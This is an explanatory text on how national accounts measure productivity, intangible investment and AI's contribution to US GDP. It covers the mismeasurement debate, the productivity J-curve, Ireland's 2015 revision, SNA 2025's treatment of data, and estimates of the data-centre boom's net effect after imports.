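American output per hour worked grew by 2.8 per cent a year from 1995 to 2004 but by only 1.3 per cent a year from 2005 to 2015, according to Syverson's *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown* (2016). Facebook, YouTube and Google Maps all appeared after the slowdown began, so some economists suspected that growth had continued in a form the accounts could not record. Syverson calculated that GDP would have been about $3 trillion higher, or $9,200 per person, without the slowdown, so the accounts would have to be missing that much output to explain all of it. Byrne and colleagues also arrived at $3 trillion, in 2009 prices, for the business sector alone, which is 24 per cent of the sector's output.

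Errors in the statistics can explain a slowdown only if they got worse. Missing half a point of growth every year makes measured growth too low, but doesn't make it slow down. Byrne and colleagues corrected for several known errors, including price indexes that missed improvements in computers and software, and intangible investment that the accounts left out. The corrections added about 0.5 points a year to productivity growth from 1995 to 2004, but only 0.2 points from 2004 to 2014. Computer prices were still wrong in the later period, but the error affected GDP less because the United States was making fewer computers. Correcting the data made the slowdown about 0.3 points larger.

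Free services did little to close the gap. Better internet connections added 0.04 points a year after 2004, up from 0.01 before, and the wider choice from online shopping added about 0.04, up from 0.02. The largest estimate that Byrne and colleagues considered came from Brynjolfsson and Joo Hee Oh, who valued the growing amount of time people spent online. They estimated that this created an average of $25 billion of new surplus each year from 2002 to 2011, equivalent to about 0.3 points of growth. The slowdown in the business sector was more than 1.75 points. A service as valuable as Facebook would add 0.05 to 0.11 points, so it would take between 16 and 35 of them to offset the slowdown.

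The later choice experiments do not necessarily overturn this conclusion, because they estimate the total value of search engines. Americans were already using search engines before 2004, so only the increase in their value since then could offset the slowdown. If 200 million Americans each valued search engines at $17,530 a year, the total would be $3.5 trillion, enough to fill the whole gap if all of it were new. The ranking experiment would put the total at between $100 billion and $200 billion.

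Some of the evidence does not depend on estimating what free services are worth. Syverson (2017) found that productivity had slowed in dozens of countries, and that the size of the slowdown was unrelated to how intensively each country used or produced information technology. If unrecorded digital services were the cause, the countries that relied most on the technology should have slowed the most. This test could miss an error that was the same size in every country, which is possible because free services spread across borders quickly. But Byrne and colleagues found that the slowdown was also pronounced in wholesale and retail trade, manufacturing and other industries whose output is relatively easy to measure.

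Syverson also looked at the gap between national income and measured output. The gap had opened before productivity slowed, and Syverson found that it reflected unusually high profits, not wages, which suggests that it did not come from companies paying workers to make things they gave away. This evidence is weaker than the comparison between countries because a free service should not create such a gap. As the example of the chatbot company shows, the wages paid to produce the service reduce profits by the same amount.

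Both studies conclude that the errors are real but far too small to explain the slowdown. Their conclusion covers the period up to about 2015. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) argues that AI could lead to much larger errors because the supply of human labour need not limit its output.

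## How do the accounts treat software, research, data and other intangible investment?

Intangible capital consists of lasting productive assets without physical form, such as software, research findings, data, designs and ways of organising a firm. For most of the twentieth century, national accountants treated spending on nearly all of it as an intermediate input, like the flour a bakery uses. Since the 1990s they have reclassified several kinds of this spending as investment, which has raised GDP each time.

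### What reclassification changes

Suppose the bakery in the bread economy buys software for 20 and uses it for five years. It still sells 250 worth of bread, buys 160 worth of flour and pays its two workers 65 in total.

| Bakery, year of purchase | Software as intermediate input | Software as investment |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 250 | 250 |
| Intermediate inputs | 180 | 160 |
| Value added | 70 | 90 |
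| Wages | 65 | 65 |
| Profit before depreciation | 5 | 25 |
| Depreciation of the software | 0 | 4 |
| Profit after depreciation | 5 | 21 |
| Software in the capital stock at year end | 0 | 16 |
| Value added per worker | 35 | 45 |

If a domestic firm makes the software and buys nothing from other firms, it adds 20 to GDP under either treatment. GDP is therefore 250 if software is an intermediate input and 270 if it is investment.

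The new treatment mostly changes when profit is recorded. Over the next four years the bakery buys no software, and its annual profit is 25 under the old treatment and 21 after depreciation under the new one. Total profit over the five years is 105 under both treatments, but total GDP is 20 higher under the new one because GDP does not subtract depreciation.

Counting software spending in GDP raises measured growth only if that spending grows faster than the rest of the economy, or if software prices fall faster than other prices. If software spending is always the same share of the economy, counting it raises GDP by the same percentage every year and does not change the growth rate.

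### Software in 1999 and research in 2013

American statisticians had left business software out of investment because they lacked data, according to *Changing the Treatment of Software Expenditures in the National Accounts* (McCue, 1998), a Congressional Budget Office memorandum. Most software met the definition of an investment good, and software preinstalled on new computers was already counted because the computers' price included it. McCue estimated that counting the software businesses bought would have raised investment in 1995 by $47 billion, or 4.5 per cent, and GDP by 0.7 per cent. GDP growth at current prices would have stayed at 4.6 per cent. The effect on real growth depended on how fast software prices were falling, which no price index yet measured. It would have been almost 0.1 percentage points if they were falling by 3 per cent a year, and about 0.2 if they were falling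 by 15 per cent.

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) began counting software as investment in October 1999, including programs that organisations write for themselves. BEA's *Recognition of Business and Government Expenditures for Software as Investment* (2000) puts total software investment at $159 billion in 1998, up from $1 billion in 1966. Business software investment was about 1.4 per cent of GDP. Software made up 8.5 per cent of private fixed investment but only 1.2 per cent of the private capital stock, because BEA assumes that a program lasts three to five years, much less than most other assets.

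In-house software made up a third of the total. Because it isn't sold, BEA valued it at what it cost to produce. BEA multiplied the number of programmers and systems analysts by their pay, added overheads, and counted half of the result as investment, a share it took from a private study. It excluded the cost of maintaining old programs, including repairs for the Y2K date problem.

The price indexes needed more guesswork. From 1959 to 1998, the measured price of packaged software fell by about 10 per cent a year, while that of in-house business software rose by about 4 per cent. BEA based the in-house index on programmers' pay and other input costs, and assumed that programmers had little chance to become more efficient because each program was a one-off. For custom software, it averaged the two indexes, giving packaged software a weight of 25 per cent and in-house software 75 per cent, and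 it admits that it chose these weights arbitrarily. On these assumptions, software accounted for 0.15 to 0.20 percentage points of average annual real growth between 1989 and 1998.

BEA also began counting research as investment in July 2013, when it adopted a recommendation of the 2008 SNA. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (2013) explained that research is long-lasting, that producers use it repeatedly and that someone can own it. It applied the same reasoning to films, books, music and other artistic originals, and grouped these and research with software as "intellectual property products". The Concord Coalition, a group that campaigns on the federal budget, reported that the whole revision raised GDP for 2012 by $560 billion, to $16.2 trillion, with research contributing about $400 billion of the increase and entertainment $74 billion.

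The revision also lowered US research spending as a share of GDP, from 2.84 to 2.75 per cent for 2011, according to the National Science Board's *R&D in the U.S. National Income and Product Accounts* (2018). The amount spent on research was unchanged, but measured GDP was larger.

### How much stays outside

Software and research are only part of what firms spend in the hope of future income. In *Intangible Capital and Economic Growth*, Corrado, Hulten and Sichel (2006) proposed defining investment more broadly, as any use of resources that reduces consumption now to increase it later. They estimated total business spending on each type of intangible and judged how much of it had effects lasting more than a year. They counted only about 60 per cent of advertising spending, because some advertisements, such as those for a week's sale, soon lose their value.

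| Billions of dollars a year, 1998–2000 | Total spending | Investment | Already in the accounts | Assumed depreciation per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software and other computerised information | 154 | 154 | 151 | 33% |
| Scientific research | 201 | 201 | 16 | 20% |
| Other product development, including films | 223 | 223 | 40 | 20% |
| Brands | 235 | 140 | 0 | 60% |
| Training, management and organisation | 407 | 365 | 0 | 40% |
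| Total (with rounding) | 1,220 | 1,085 | 205 | |

Total intangible investment was 1.2 times what businesses invested in buildings and equipment. By 2000–03 it was more than a third larger. Counting all of it would have raised the measured output of non-farm businesses by about 12 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent in the 1950s.

Accountants object to treating spending on intangibles as capital for several reasons. A firm that trains its own staff has no invoice to show what the training was worth. An auditor cannot inspect last year's knowledge, competitors may copy it, and many people can use it at once without wearing it out. Corrado and colleagues reply that these features make intangibles hard to measure but do not affect whether they last. Some firms also construct their own buildings, and nobody treats those as intermediate inputs just because there is no invoice.

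The reply works well for training, which makes workers more productive, but less well for brands. If two bakeries each spend 10 on lasting advertisements and end up with the same customers as before, the test counts 20 of investment, even though the country can't bake any more bread. The figures for organisation are also rough, since they rest partly on management consultants' revenue and on an estimate of how much time executives spend improving their firms.

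Even so, the official reforms have been selective. Brands, training and organisation, which made up nearly half of the investment in the table, are still outside GDP.

Counting intangibles as investment also changes how income is divided between labour and capital. By the conventional measure, business output in 2000–03 generated about $6,986 billion of income a year, of which $4,915 billion (70 per cent) was pay. Including intangible investment raises income to $8,192 billion. Pay is unchanged, so its share falls to 60 per cent, and all the extra income goes to the owners of capital. With intangibles included, pay's share also declined over the decades, whereas the conventional share had looked roughly constant.

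To see what intangibles do to measured productivity, economists use growth accounting, which divides output growth among its sources:

$$g_Q = s_L g_L + s_K g_K + s_R g_R + g_A$$

Each g is a growth rate and each s is a share of total income. Q is output, L is labour, K is tangible capital and R is the stock of intangible capital. The last term, the growth of total factor productivity, is the part of output growth that the inputs do not explain. Including all intangibles lowers it from 1.42 to 1.08 percentage points a year for 1995 to 2003, because some of what had looked like unexplained efficiency was the return on earlier intangible investment. Growth in output per hour sped up after 1995 by almost the same amount with or without intangibles.

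### The productivity J-curve

The errors partly cancel over the long periods those calculations cover, but they can be much larger while firms are adapting to a new technology. Suppose a firm uses 100 hours of labour a year, and each hour produces output worth 1. In each of years 1 and 2, it moves 10 hours from production to redesigning its work around new software. Each year's redesign adds 3 to annual output from the following year on. The accounts do not count the redesign as investment.

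| Year | Recorded output | Unrecorded investment | Total output | Output due to the redesign | Total output without that contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 93 | 10 | 103 | 3 | 100 |
| 3 | 106 | 0 | 106 | 6 | 100 |

The firm's underlying efficiency never changed. It gave up some output to build an asset, which then raised output. But a statistician who sees 100 hours of labour and the recorded output would conclude that productivity fell by 10 per cent and then rose by 18 per cent in two years. Plotted over time, recorded productivity dips and then climbs past its starting point, roughly in the shape of a J.

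If little else is changing, the error in measured productivity growth is roughly

$$s_R g_R - s_N g_N$$

where N is unrecorded investment and s<sub>N</sub> is its share of total output. Early on, investment surges while the stock is still small, so the error is negative. Later, investment levels off while the stock is still growing, so measured productivity grows too fast.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) named the pattern in *The Productivity J-Curve* and applied the idea to American computers. They inferred the hidden investment from share prices. If investors value firms at far more than their recorded assets, and the gap is largest at firms with the most software, those firms have probably built something around the software that their accountants did not record. After correcting for intangibles connected with computer hardware and software, they estimated that the level of total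 factor productivity was 15.9 percent higher than the official measure by the end of 2017.

That figure depends on how share prices are interpreted. Investors also pay more for a firm when it faces little competition or when they are too optimistic, and neither is an asset the firm built. The figure is also a gap in the level of productivity that accumulated over many years, so it does not by itself show how much of the slowdown after 2004 was measurement error.

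The theory is also a weak tool for prediction, because in its early years a technology that needs a lot of hidden investment produces the same disappointing figures as one that doesn't work. Forecasters can tell the two apart before the gains arrive only if they have separate evidence of the investment, such as records of hours spent on retraining and redesign.

Brookings' *Counting AI* applies the J-curve to artificial intelligence. It says that when firms build models, curate datasets, write prompt libraries and change their routines, the accounts treat most of this work as running costs. That is too sweeping for models, since BEA has counted in-house software as investment since 1999 and research since 2013. The claim is fair for changes in routine, which fall in the largest category that Corrado and colleagues found outside the accounts. If those changes are extensive, productivity in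 industries that adopt AI early could look weak at first, and part of a later surge would be the return on work that the accounts did not count as investment.

### Ireland in 2015

Capitalising intangibles creates a further problem because a company can move a patent to another country without moving any workers. In March 2016 Ireland's Central Statistics Office estimated that GDP had grown by 7.8 per cent in 2015. In July it raised the figure to 26.3 per cent, although employment had grown by less than 3 per cent. The American economist Paul Krugman called the result "leprechaun economics", but the office had followed the international rules. A few multinational companies had moved intellectual property to Irish subsidiaries, and the income from it had become part of Irish GDP.

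An Irish subsidiary might sell phones for 300, paying a factory in Asia 200 to make them and its own staff in Ireland 10. If an affiliate in another country owns the patents and charges a royalty of 90, Irish value added is 300 − 200 − 90 = 10. If the group then transfers the patents to the Irish subsidiary, the royalty disappears and Irish value added rises to 100, though the same people do the same work. The phones need never pass through Ireland, because the accounts record exports according to who owns the goods.

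Gross national income (GNI), which excludes income that belongs to foreigners, removes only part of the distortion. Suppose the patents lose 70 in value each year. The subsidiary's value added of 100 then consists of 10 in wages, 70 in depreciation and 20 in profit.

| | Before the transfer | After the transfer |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | 10 | 100 |
| Profit belonging to foreign owners | 0 | 20 |
| GNI | 10 | 80 |
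| Depreciation of the patents | 0 | 70 |
| Modified GNI | 10 | 10 |

GNI is a gross measure, so it includes the 70 of depreciation even though no Irish resident can spend it. In 2017 the Central Statistics Office introduced modified GNI (GNI*), which excludes that depreciation. It also excludes the depreciation of aircraft owned by leasing companies in Ireland and the income of companies that have moved their headquarters there without much other activity.

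Irish GDP in 2016 was about €276 billion, while GNI* was about €189 billion. Government debt was 73 per cent of GDP but 106 per cent of GNI*, so a minister's view of how much the state could safely borrow would have depended on which measure they used. Irish officials now rely heavily on GNI*, but European budget rules still use GDP.

Modified GNI is a sensible adjustment for a country where a few companies dominate the totals and statisticians know which assets to exclude. It would be harder to apply in a large economy, where domestic firms own most of the intellectual property and its depreciation is a real cost to residents. It also doesn't settle which country the income belongs to. The patents help produce the phones, and if every country excluded them, no country's accounts would include their contribution. The same question arises for AI models, which are as easy to move between countries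 as patents.

### Data and AI in SNA 2025

SNA 2025 extends investment again by recognising data as a produced asset. Until now the accounts have counted database software and the cost of organising the data, but not the data itself. The new edition also lists AI separately as a type of software. Its sponsors, including the United Nations and the IMF, aim for countries to adopt it in 2029 or 2030. The previous edition, SNA 2008, took about as long to adopt, with research entering American GDP in 2013 and the European Union's accounts in 2014.

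Corrado (2025), in *Review of “Making AI Count”*, calls the AI category "next to useless" because companies now build AI into existing products. Microsoft Office with an AI assistant could count as AI software or as a better version of Office. An AI add-on sold by another company would clearly count as AI, but the same ambiguity would arise if Microsoft bought that company and built the add-on into Office. Corrado prefers to study software as a whole, and cites work with Bontadini and others that attributes about half of the growth in American labour productivity from 2017 to 2024 to software and software research. That figure includes much ordinary software, so it does not measure AI's contribution.

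The rules for data will probably have little effect on growth. In 2022 two BEA economists, José Bayoán Santiago Calderón and Dylan Rassier, published experimental estimates of the value of the data that American businesses produce for their own use. They applied machine learning to online job advertisements to estimate the share of each occupation's time spent collecting and organising data, then added up the pay and other costs of that time. By their estimate, annual investment in data rose from $84 billion in 2002 to $186 billion in 2021.

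Both figures are about 0.8 per cent of GDP, so counting data would have made the American economy larger by that proportion at the beginning and end of the період, with almost no effect on its average growth at current prices. The series stops before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and the effect on growth would be larger if spending on data has risen rapidly since then.

### Does cost measure what data is worth?

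Like the BEA estimates, SNA 2025 values data by the sum of the costs of producing it: labour, purchased inputs and wear on equipment, plus a mark-up for expected profit if a commercial firm produces it. If the bakery spends 5 recording what its customers buy, the accounts show an asset worth about 5, whether the records later help it earn 50 or nothing. Statisticians already value in-house software and research this way, because firms can report what they spent but rarely know what the result would sell for.

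AI makes the gap between an asset's cost and its value harder to ignore. Suppose a hospital group spends 10 on a collection of labelled scans, and a model trained on it earns 4 a year. Engineers then find a better training method, and a new model trained on the same scans earns 40 a year. The scans are now far more valuable, but their cost is still 10. The value of the data depends on the value of the models that firms make from it, which Coyle and Poquiz call a circularity. A statistician valuing the scans by their earnings would also have to decide how much of the 40 came from the engineers and the computers.

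Corrado thinks the objection matters little for measuring capital in the national accounts. Firms use the same data for several purposes, and the accounts combine data of many ages, so the total should be more stable than the value of any one dataset. This is persuasive when some datasets gain value while others lose it, but it fails if a new technique makes almost every large archive more valuable at once, because the errors would then run in the same direction and not cancel out.

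An error of that kind would distort the balance sheet more than GDP. The hospital group produced the scans when it collected and labelled them. Their later rise in value, like a rise in the price of the bakery's building, is a gain on an existing asset and is not part of GDP. The new model's earnings enter GDP as its owner sells the service. Cost therefore measures a country's annual production of data tolerably well, but it is a poor guide to the value of its whole stock.

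Valuing data at cost also assigns little value to material that developers obtain almost free. As Corrado notes, the proposal to capitalise data grew out of enthusiasm for "big data" before language models arrived, and it suits the private records that a firm keeps for its own use. A developer that collects public web pages records only the expense of gathering and cleaning them, which may be tiny compared with the effort of the people who wrote them.

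Coyle and Poquiz suggest two ways to learn more about the value of data. Researchers could train models with and without a particular dataset and compare their performance, though developers often keep their training data secret. Data exchanges, which China and Britain are trying out, could eventually supply market prices. That would require standard units, which exist for financial data but not for most of the data that goes into a model.

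Cost-based valuation is more problematic when AI produces the asset. Suppose one of the bakery's employees used to spend time worth 20 each year writing new software for it, and an AI tool now produces equivalent programs for 1. Recorded investment falls from 20 to 1. If statisticians still deflate this investment with an index based on programmers' pay, as BEA did in 1999, the accounts will show that the bakery has almost stopped investing in software, even though it gets as many new programs as before.

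## Where does AI appear in GDP today?

The national accounts have no separate line for AI. AI now affects GDP mainly through spending on data centres, the buildings full of specialised computers on which companies train and run AI models.

### One data centre in the accounts

Suppose a cloud company spends 100 on a data centre, with 60 going to imported chips and 40 to domestic firms for construction, wiring and cooling. Investment rises by 100, imports rise by 60, and GDP rises by 100 − 60 = 40, which is the value added by the builders and their suppliers. Real data centres have a similar mix of costs. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) estimates that server racks make up about two-thirds of the total. Land makes up another 3 per cent, which GDP excludes because nobody produced the land.

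If the country builds one such data centre every year, GDP is 40 higher each year than it would otherwise be. But this raises growth only in the first year, because each later year is compared with a year that already included the same 40. Investment has to keep rising to keep adding to growth.

Once the data centre is running, its effect on GDP depends on who buys its services. In the bread economy, the farm and the mill together add 160 and the bakery adds 90. Suppose the data centre's owner sells an AI service for 20 a year and buys nothing from other firms.

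| | Bakery's value added | AI supplier's value added | GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI service | 90 | 0 | 250 |
| Households buy it | 90 | 20 | 270 |
| The bakery buys it and sells the same bread | 70 | 20 | 250 |
| The bakery buys it and gets 30 more bread from the same flour | 100 | 20 | 280 |
| The bakery buys it from a foreign supplier and sells the same bread | 70 | 0 | 230 |

A household subscription is final consumption, so it adds 20 to GDP as long as the household doesn't cut its other spending. If the bakery buys the service, the service is an intermediate input, like the advertising in the earlier example, and 20 of value added moves from the bakery to the AI supplier. If the service lets the bakery cut its wage bill by 25, the bakery's profit rises by 5, but GDP is still 250. GDP rises only if someone produces more. That could be the bakery or a former employee in a new job, in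 which case the gain appears in the new employer's industry.

Governments and foreign customers are final users too. A developer that rents computers to train a model is investing in research, so its spending on them also counts directly towards GDP. Carpinelli and colleagues know of no data on how AI services divide between final and intermediate use. The closest trade category, exports of computer services, had an annual rate of $82 billion in the third quarter of 2025, but it includes ordinary cloud services. Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, found that the volume of these exports grew by 15 per cent in the year to the second quarter of 2026 but was still a tiny part of the economy.

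### Technology investment before and after imports

In 2025 American companies bought computers at a record pace, and most came from abroad. Carpinelli and colleagues compared technology investment with technology imports for the first three quarters.

| Annualised per cent or percentage points, 2025 | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of investment in computers | 104 | 62 | 46 |
| Growth of computer imports | 236 | 47 | 24 |
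| GDP growth | −0.6 | 3.8 | 4.3 |
| Contribution of technology investment, minus technology imports | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Contribution of consumer spending | 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 |

Technology investment contributed more than a percentage point to growth in the first quarter before subtracting imports, and 0.3 points after. The paper puts the average net contribution at around 20 per cent of growth over the nine months, although the quarterly figures add up to 1.1 of 7.5 points, or about 15 per cent. Consumer spending contributed far more than technology investment by either estimate.

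Quarterly figures of this kind are sensitive to timing. S&P Global notes that some importers were rushing to get computers into the country before new tariffs. Suppose the chips worth 60 arrive in March, and the cloud company builds the data centre and installs them in April. In the first quarter the accounts add 60 to inventories and subtract 60 as imports, so GDP does not change. In the second quarter GDP rises by 40. But an analyst who subtracts imports from fixed investment and leaves out inventories gets −60 in the first quarter and +100 in the second.

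Subtracting the full price of imported chips can also understate what the United States earns from them. American companies such as Nvidia design most AI chips, while factories in Asia make them and firms in Mexico and elsewhere assemble the servers. Suppose 30 of the 60 pays for American design work. If the accounts record that 30 as an export, the data centre and its chips add 70 to GDP. If the designer books the income in a foreign subsidiary, they add only 40. Carpinelli and colleagues warn that American figures may omit some of this income, the reverse of what happened in Ireland, where recorded income rose when companies moved their patents there.

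### What the data centres may earn

Carpinelli and colleagues expect AI services to add to GDP on a scale comparable to the investment itself. Their argument starts from the cost of one rack of 72 chips, which is about $4.5 million including its share of the building. In October 2025 cloud companies quoted rents of $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year for such a rack, and running costs were about $0.2 million. At the lowest rent, a rack in constant use would pay for itself in

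$$\frac{4.5}{6.6 - 0.2} = 0.7 \text{ years}$$

Allowing for overheads, idle time and discounts, the estimate is about one year. If data centres are full and most of their services go to final users, annual sales should be about as large as the investment.

The forecast's weak point is its assumption about final users. Many racks go to AI developers, who use them to serve their own customers. If a developer charges those customers less than it pays in rent, GDP includes only what the customers paid, as with the loss-making chatbot company described earlier. Some evidence from 2025 supports the forecast. The value added of technology industries, which includes sales as well as the production of equipment, contributed 0.5 percentage points to growth in the first quarter and 0.7 in the second, slightly more than investment minus imports.

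GDP also overstates the gain from equipment that wears out quickly, because it doesn't subtract depreciation. If the chips worth 60 last four years, they lose 15 in value each year. A data centre that sells services worth 20 a year to households then adds 20 to GDP but less than 5 to net product, and the owner has to import another set of chips every four years.

### Why published shares range so widely

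In July 2026, three Federal Reserve economists proposed a way to track AI's contribution to GDP growth every quarter. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) adds up the contributions of software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then adjusts for trade in computers and parts. According to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026), this method gives 0.73 percentage points for the first quarter of 2026, after subtracting 0.45 points for net imports of computers and parts. The economy grew at an annualised 2.1 per cent that quarter, so AI-related spending made up 35 per cent of growth, or 56 per cent before subtracting imports.

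Soto and colleagues call the measure imperfect. It includes all software and power facilities, even those unrelated to AI, but leaves out communication equipment, some of which goes into data centres. The trade adjustment is also rough, because the accounts do not show how many imported computers went to businesses and how many to consumers. Soto and colleagues estimate the business share from capital goods' share of combined imports of capital and consumer goods. If that share were 60 per cent, they would subtract only 60 per cent of computer imports. When most imported computers are servers, this method subtracts too little and makes the estimated contribution too high.

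The range of estimates was even wider for the first half of 2025, when analysts all had much the same data.

| What the analyst counted | What the analyst compared it with | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Investment in information-processing equipment and software | GDP growth | 92% |
| Spending on data centres and high technology | Growth in final private domestic demand | 80% |
| AI-driven investment | GDP growth | 70% |
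| Value added of technology industries | GDP growth | about 40% |
| Technology investment minus technology imports | GDP growth | 28% |

The 92 per cent figure comes from the Harvard economist Jason Furman, as Fortune (2025) reported. S&P Global calculated the 80 per cent figure using a total that leaves out trade, government spending and inventories. The 70 per cent figure is from the investment firm Evercore ISI, which got a much lower share once it subtracted imports. The last two rows use figures from Carpinelli and colleagues.

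These percentages look large because growth was slow. GDP grew by an average of only 1.6 per cent in the first half of 2025, so the net technology contribution of about 0.45 points was more than a quarter of growth. In the third quarter, a contribution of 0.2 points was 5 per cent of growth. GDP shrank in the first quarter, so a share of growth for that quarter would be meaningless.

### What would have happened without the boom?

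An accounting share does not show how much slower the economy would have grown without AI. If the builders in the example would otherwise have put up a warehouse for 40, the data centre adds nothing to GDP in the year it is built. In 2025, Furman guessed that without the AI boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices might have made up about half of the lost growth.

A year later he tested the question with the Federal Reserve's main model of the American economy. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, took spending on computers, communication equipment and data-centre construction and counted only the part above its 2015–2022 trend. By the third quarter of 2026 this extra spending had reached 1.3 per cent of GDP. He assumed that 75 per cent of it went on imports, which leaves

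$$1.3 \times 0.25 \approx 0.3$$

per cent of GDP for domestic producers. The model's answer was also about 0.3 per cent, so the extra spending by people who earned money from the boom and the drag from higher interest rates roughly cancelled out. Adding the rise in share prices, which made households richer and more willing to spend, brought the total to 0.6 per cent. Unemployment was about 0.3 percentage points lower than it would have been.

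Over the past year, spending on non-residential construction other than data centres and power fell by 13 per cent after adjusting for costs, and factory construction fell by 22 per cent. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) similarly describes lower housing investment as offsetting the data centres' upward pressure on interest rates. The timing is consistent with data centres crowding out other projects, but does not prove it.

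Furman's result depends heavily on the share of imports. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper published in November, estimates that share at about half, according to a Chinese news report (金融界, *美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差*, 2026). With that figure, domestic producers would receive 0.65 per cent of GDP instead of 0.3 per cent.

The choice of categories matters just as much. An annualised contribution of 0.73 points makes GDP about 0.18 per cent larger after one quarter. That is more than half of what Furman attributes to the buildout over more than two years. But Soto and colleagues count all growth in software spending, while Furman excludes software and growth that was already under way before 2023.

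AI equipment and software may have added close to nothing, net of imports, to GDP growth in the third quarter of 2026. *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), an Econbrowser post by the economist Menzie Chinn, uses the GDP figures that BEA revised in late November. AI-related investment and imports were both larger than BEA had first estimated, and their effects on growth roughly cancelled out. Chinn's calculation leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations, which is mostly domestic, so AI's full contribution was probably positive.

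### Does AI use show up in productivity?

Building data centres would raise GDP for a while even if the models turned out to be useless. In *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*, BEA economists Highfill and Samuels (2026) compared industries to look for effects of using AI. They used Census Bureau surveys to find the sectors where the most companies reported using AI in 2022, and classed the top quarter as AI-intensive. These were information, real estate and rental, professional and technical services, company management, and education.

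Their method, difference-in-differences, asks whether growth changed more in these industries than elsewhere. For industry i in year t,

$$y_{it} = \alpha_i + \gamma_t + \beta(D_i \times Post_t) + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here y is productivity growth. α accounts for an industry's usual growth, and γ accounts for anything that affected all industries that year. D is 1 for AI-intensive industries and 0 for the rest, and Post is 1 in 2022 and 2023. β is the extra growth in AI-intensive industries, and the averages in the paper show where it comes from.

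| Average growth, per cent a year | 1998–2021 | 2022–23 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total factor productivity, AI-intensive | 0.75 | 2.01 | +1.26 |
| Total factor productivity, other industries | 0.47 | −0.41 | −0.88 |
| Output per unit of labour, AI-intensive | 2.91 | 2.99 | +0.08 |
| Output per unit of labour, other industries | 1.24 | 0.02 | −1.22 |

For total factor productivity, the part of growth that inputs do not explain, β is 1.26 + 0.88, or about 2.1 points a year. For labour productivity it is 1.3 points, but nearly all of that comes from a collapse in the less AI-intensive industries, which were recovering from the pandemic and coping with high energy prices. Labour productivity growth in AI-intensive industries barely rose. The gap can be attributed to AI only if, without AI, such shocks would have affected both groups equally.

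The result also depends on the year used to classify industries. When Highfill and Samuels classified them by their AI use in 2018 instead of 2022, the productivity effect fell to 0.9 points, with a standard error of 1.0, and was no longer statistically significant. The only change in the AI-intensive group was that finance replaced education. An effect that depends on one sector out of five is weak evidence about AI. Under both classifications, however, AI-intensive industries relied less on additional labour for their growth.

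The timing also raises doubts, because ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022. A sector counted as AI-intensive if as few as 7.1 per cent of its companies reported using or testing AI that year. If those companies produced a tenth of their sector's output, their annual productivity growth would have had to rise by more than 20 percentage points to raise the sector's by 2.1. Large companies use AI more, so AI users may account for more than a tenth of output, but the effect still looks too big for the technology of the time.

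In a second paper, Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices*, found that prices grew about 2 per cent a year more slowly in AI-intensive industries than the earlier pattern would predict. This result survived the switch to 2018. It is less independent of the productivity result than it seems, because in their data

$$\text{growth in output price} = \text{contribution of input prices} - \text{growth in total factor productivity}$$

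If a deflator understates price growth in an industry, the industry's output and productivity both look too high. The paper does not claim that AI caused the difference.

BEA (2026) has since extended the data to 2024. Nine of the 11 AI-intensive industries had faster total factor productivity growth than the economy as a whole from 2021 to 2024. One of them was real estate, where much of the output is the imputed rent of homeowners, and BEA says inconsistent price data may explain its result. Across the whole economy, total factor productivity grew by 0.60 per cent a year, slightly less than the 0.66 per cent of 1997 to 2021. GDP growth sped up over the same period because people worked more.

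### The latest productivity figures

More recent data look stronger in the information sector. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026) reports that the sector's real output per worker rose by 13.7 per cent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.2 per cent in the whole economy. The averages since 2010 were 7.7 and 1.2 per cent, so the sector's growth was six points above its average. The sector produces roughly a twentieth of GDP, so the extra six points added about 0.3 points to growth in output per worker across the economy.

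Some of that may have little to do with workers using AI. The information sector includes data centres, which produce a lot and employ few people, so each new one raises the sector's output per worker even if no one works differently. When other firms buy AI, the effect is similar, because value added moves into the supplier's industry even if GDP does not change. Higher productivity in the information sector is therefore good evidence that the AI industry is growing, but much weaker evidence that its customers are becoming more efficient.

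Soto and colleagues looked for gains among the customers by sorting industries by their exposure to AI. Productivity has grown faster in the most exposed group, but this was already true before generative AI, and they saw no clear break in any group's trend. Carollo and colleagues also think the effect on total productivity has been small so far, and that the recent pickup in American productivity growth mostly has causes that predate generative AI.

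Shallow use is a plausible reason for the weak figures. By early 2026 more than 40 per cent of workers used AI in their jobs, but only about 10 per cent used it every day, according to 金融界. In *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), surveyed executives reported productivity gains from AI, but the measured gains were smaller than they perceived. The figures would also be weak at this stage if AI were following the productivity J-curve, or if it were never going to raise productivity.

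AI's effect on prices is easier to see, and so far it has raised some of them. Demand from data centres has made memory chips and storage more expensive. 金融界 reports that prices for a group of consumer goods including video, audio and computing equipment rose nearly 8 per cent in the year to March 2026, after falling about 3 per cent a year over the previous three years. Software prices rose too, possibly because companies were charging for new AI features. Carollo and colleagues find these effects large enough to raise overall inflation. This is compatible with the slower price growth that Highfill and Samuels found, since data-centre builders can bid up chip prices while firms that use AI cut their costs.

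### What the accounts cannot yet separate

The accounts show fairly well how much American businesses spend on computers, software and data-centre construction, and how many computers the country imports. They do not show how much of this is for AI, because a server that runs a chatbot and a laptop for a new clerk both count as computers. Company reports are not much clearer. Soto and colleagues point out that servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of Amazon's property and equipment at the end of 2025, before depreciation, because the company also owns warehouses and delivery equipment.

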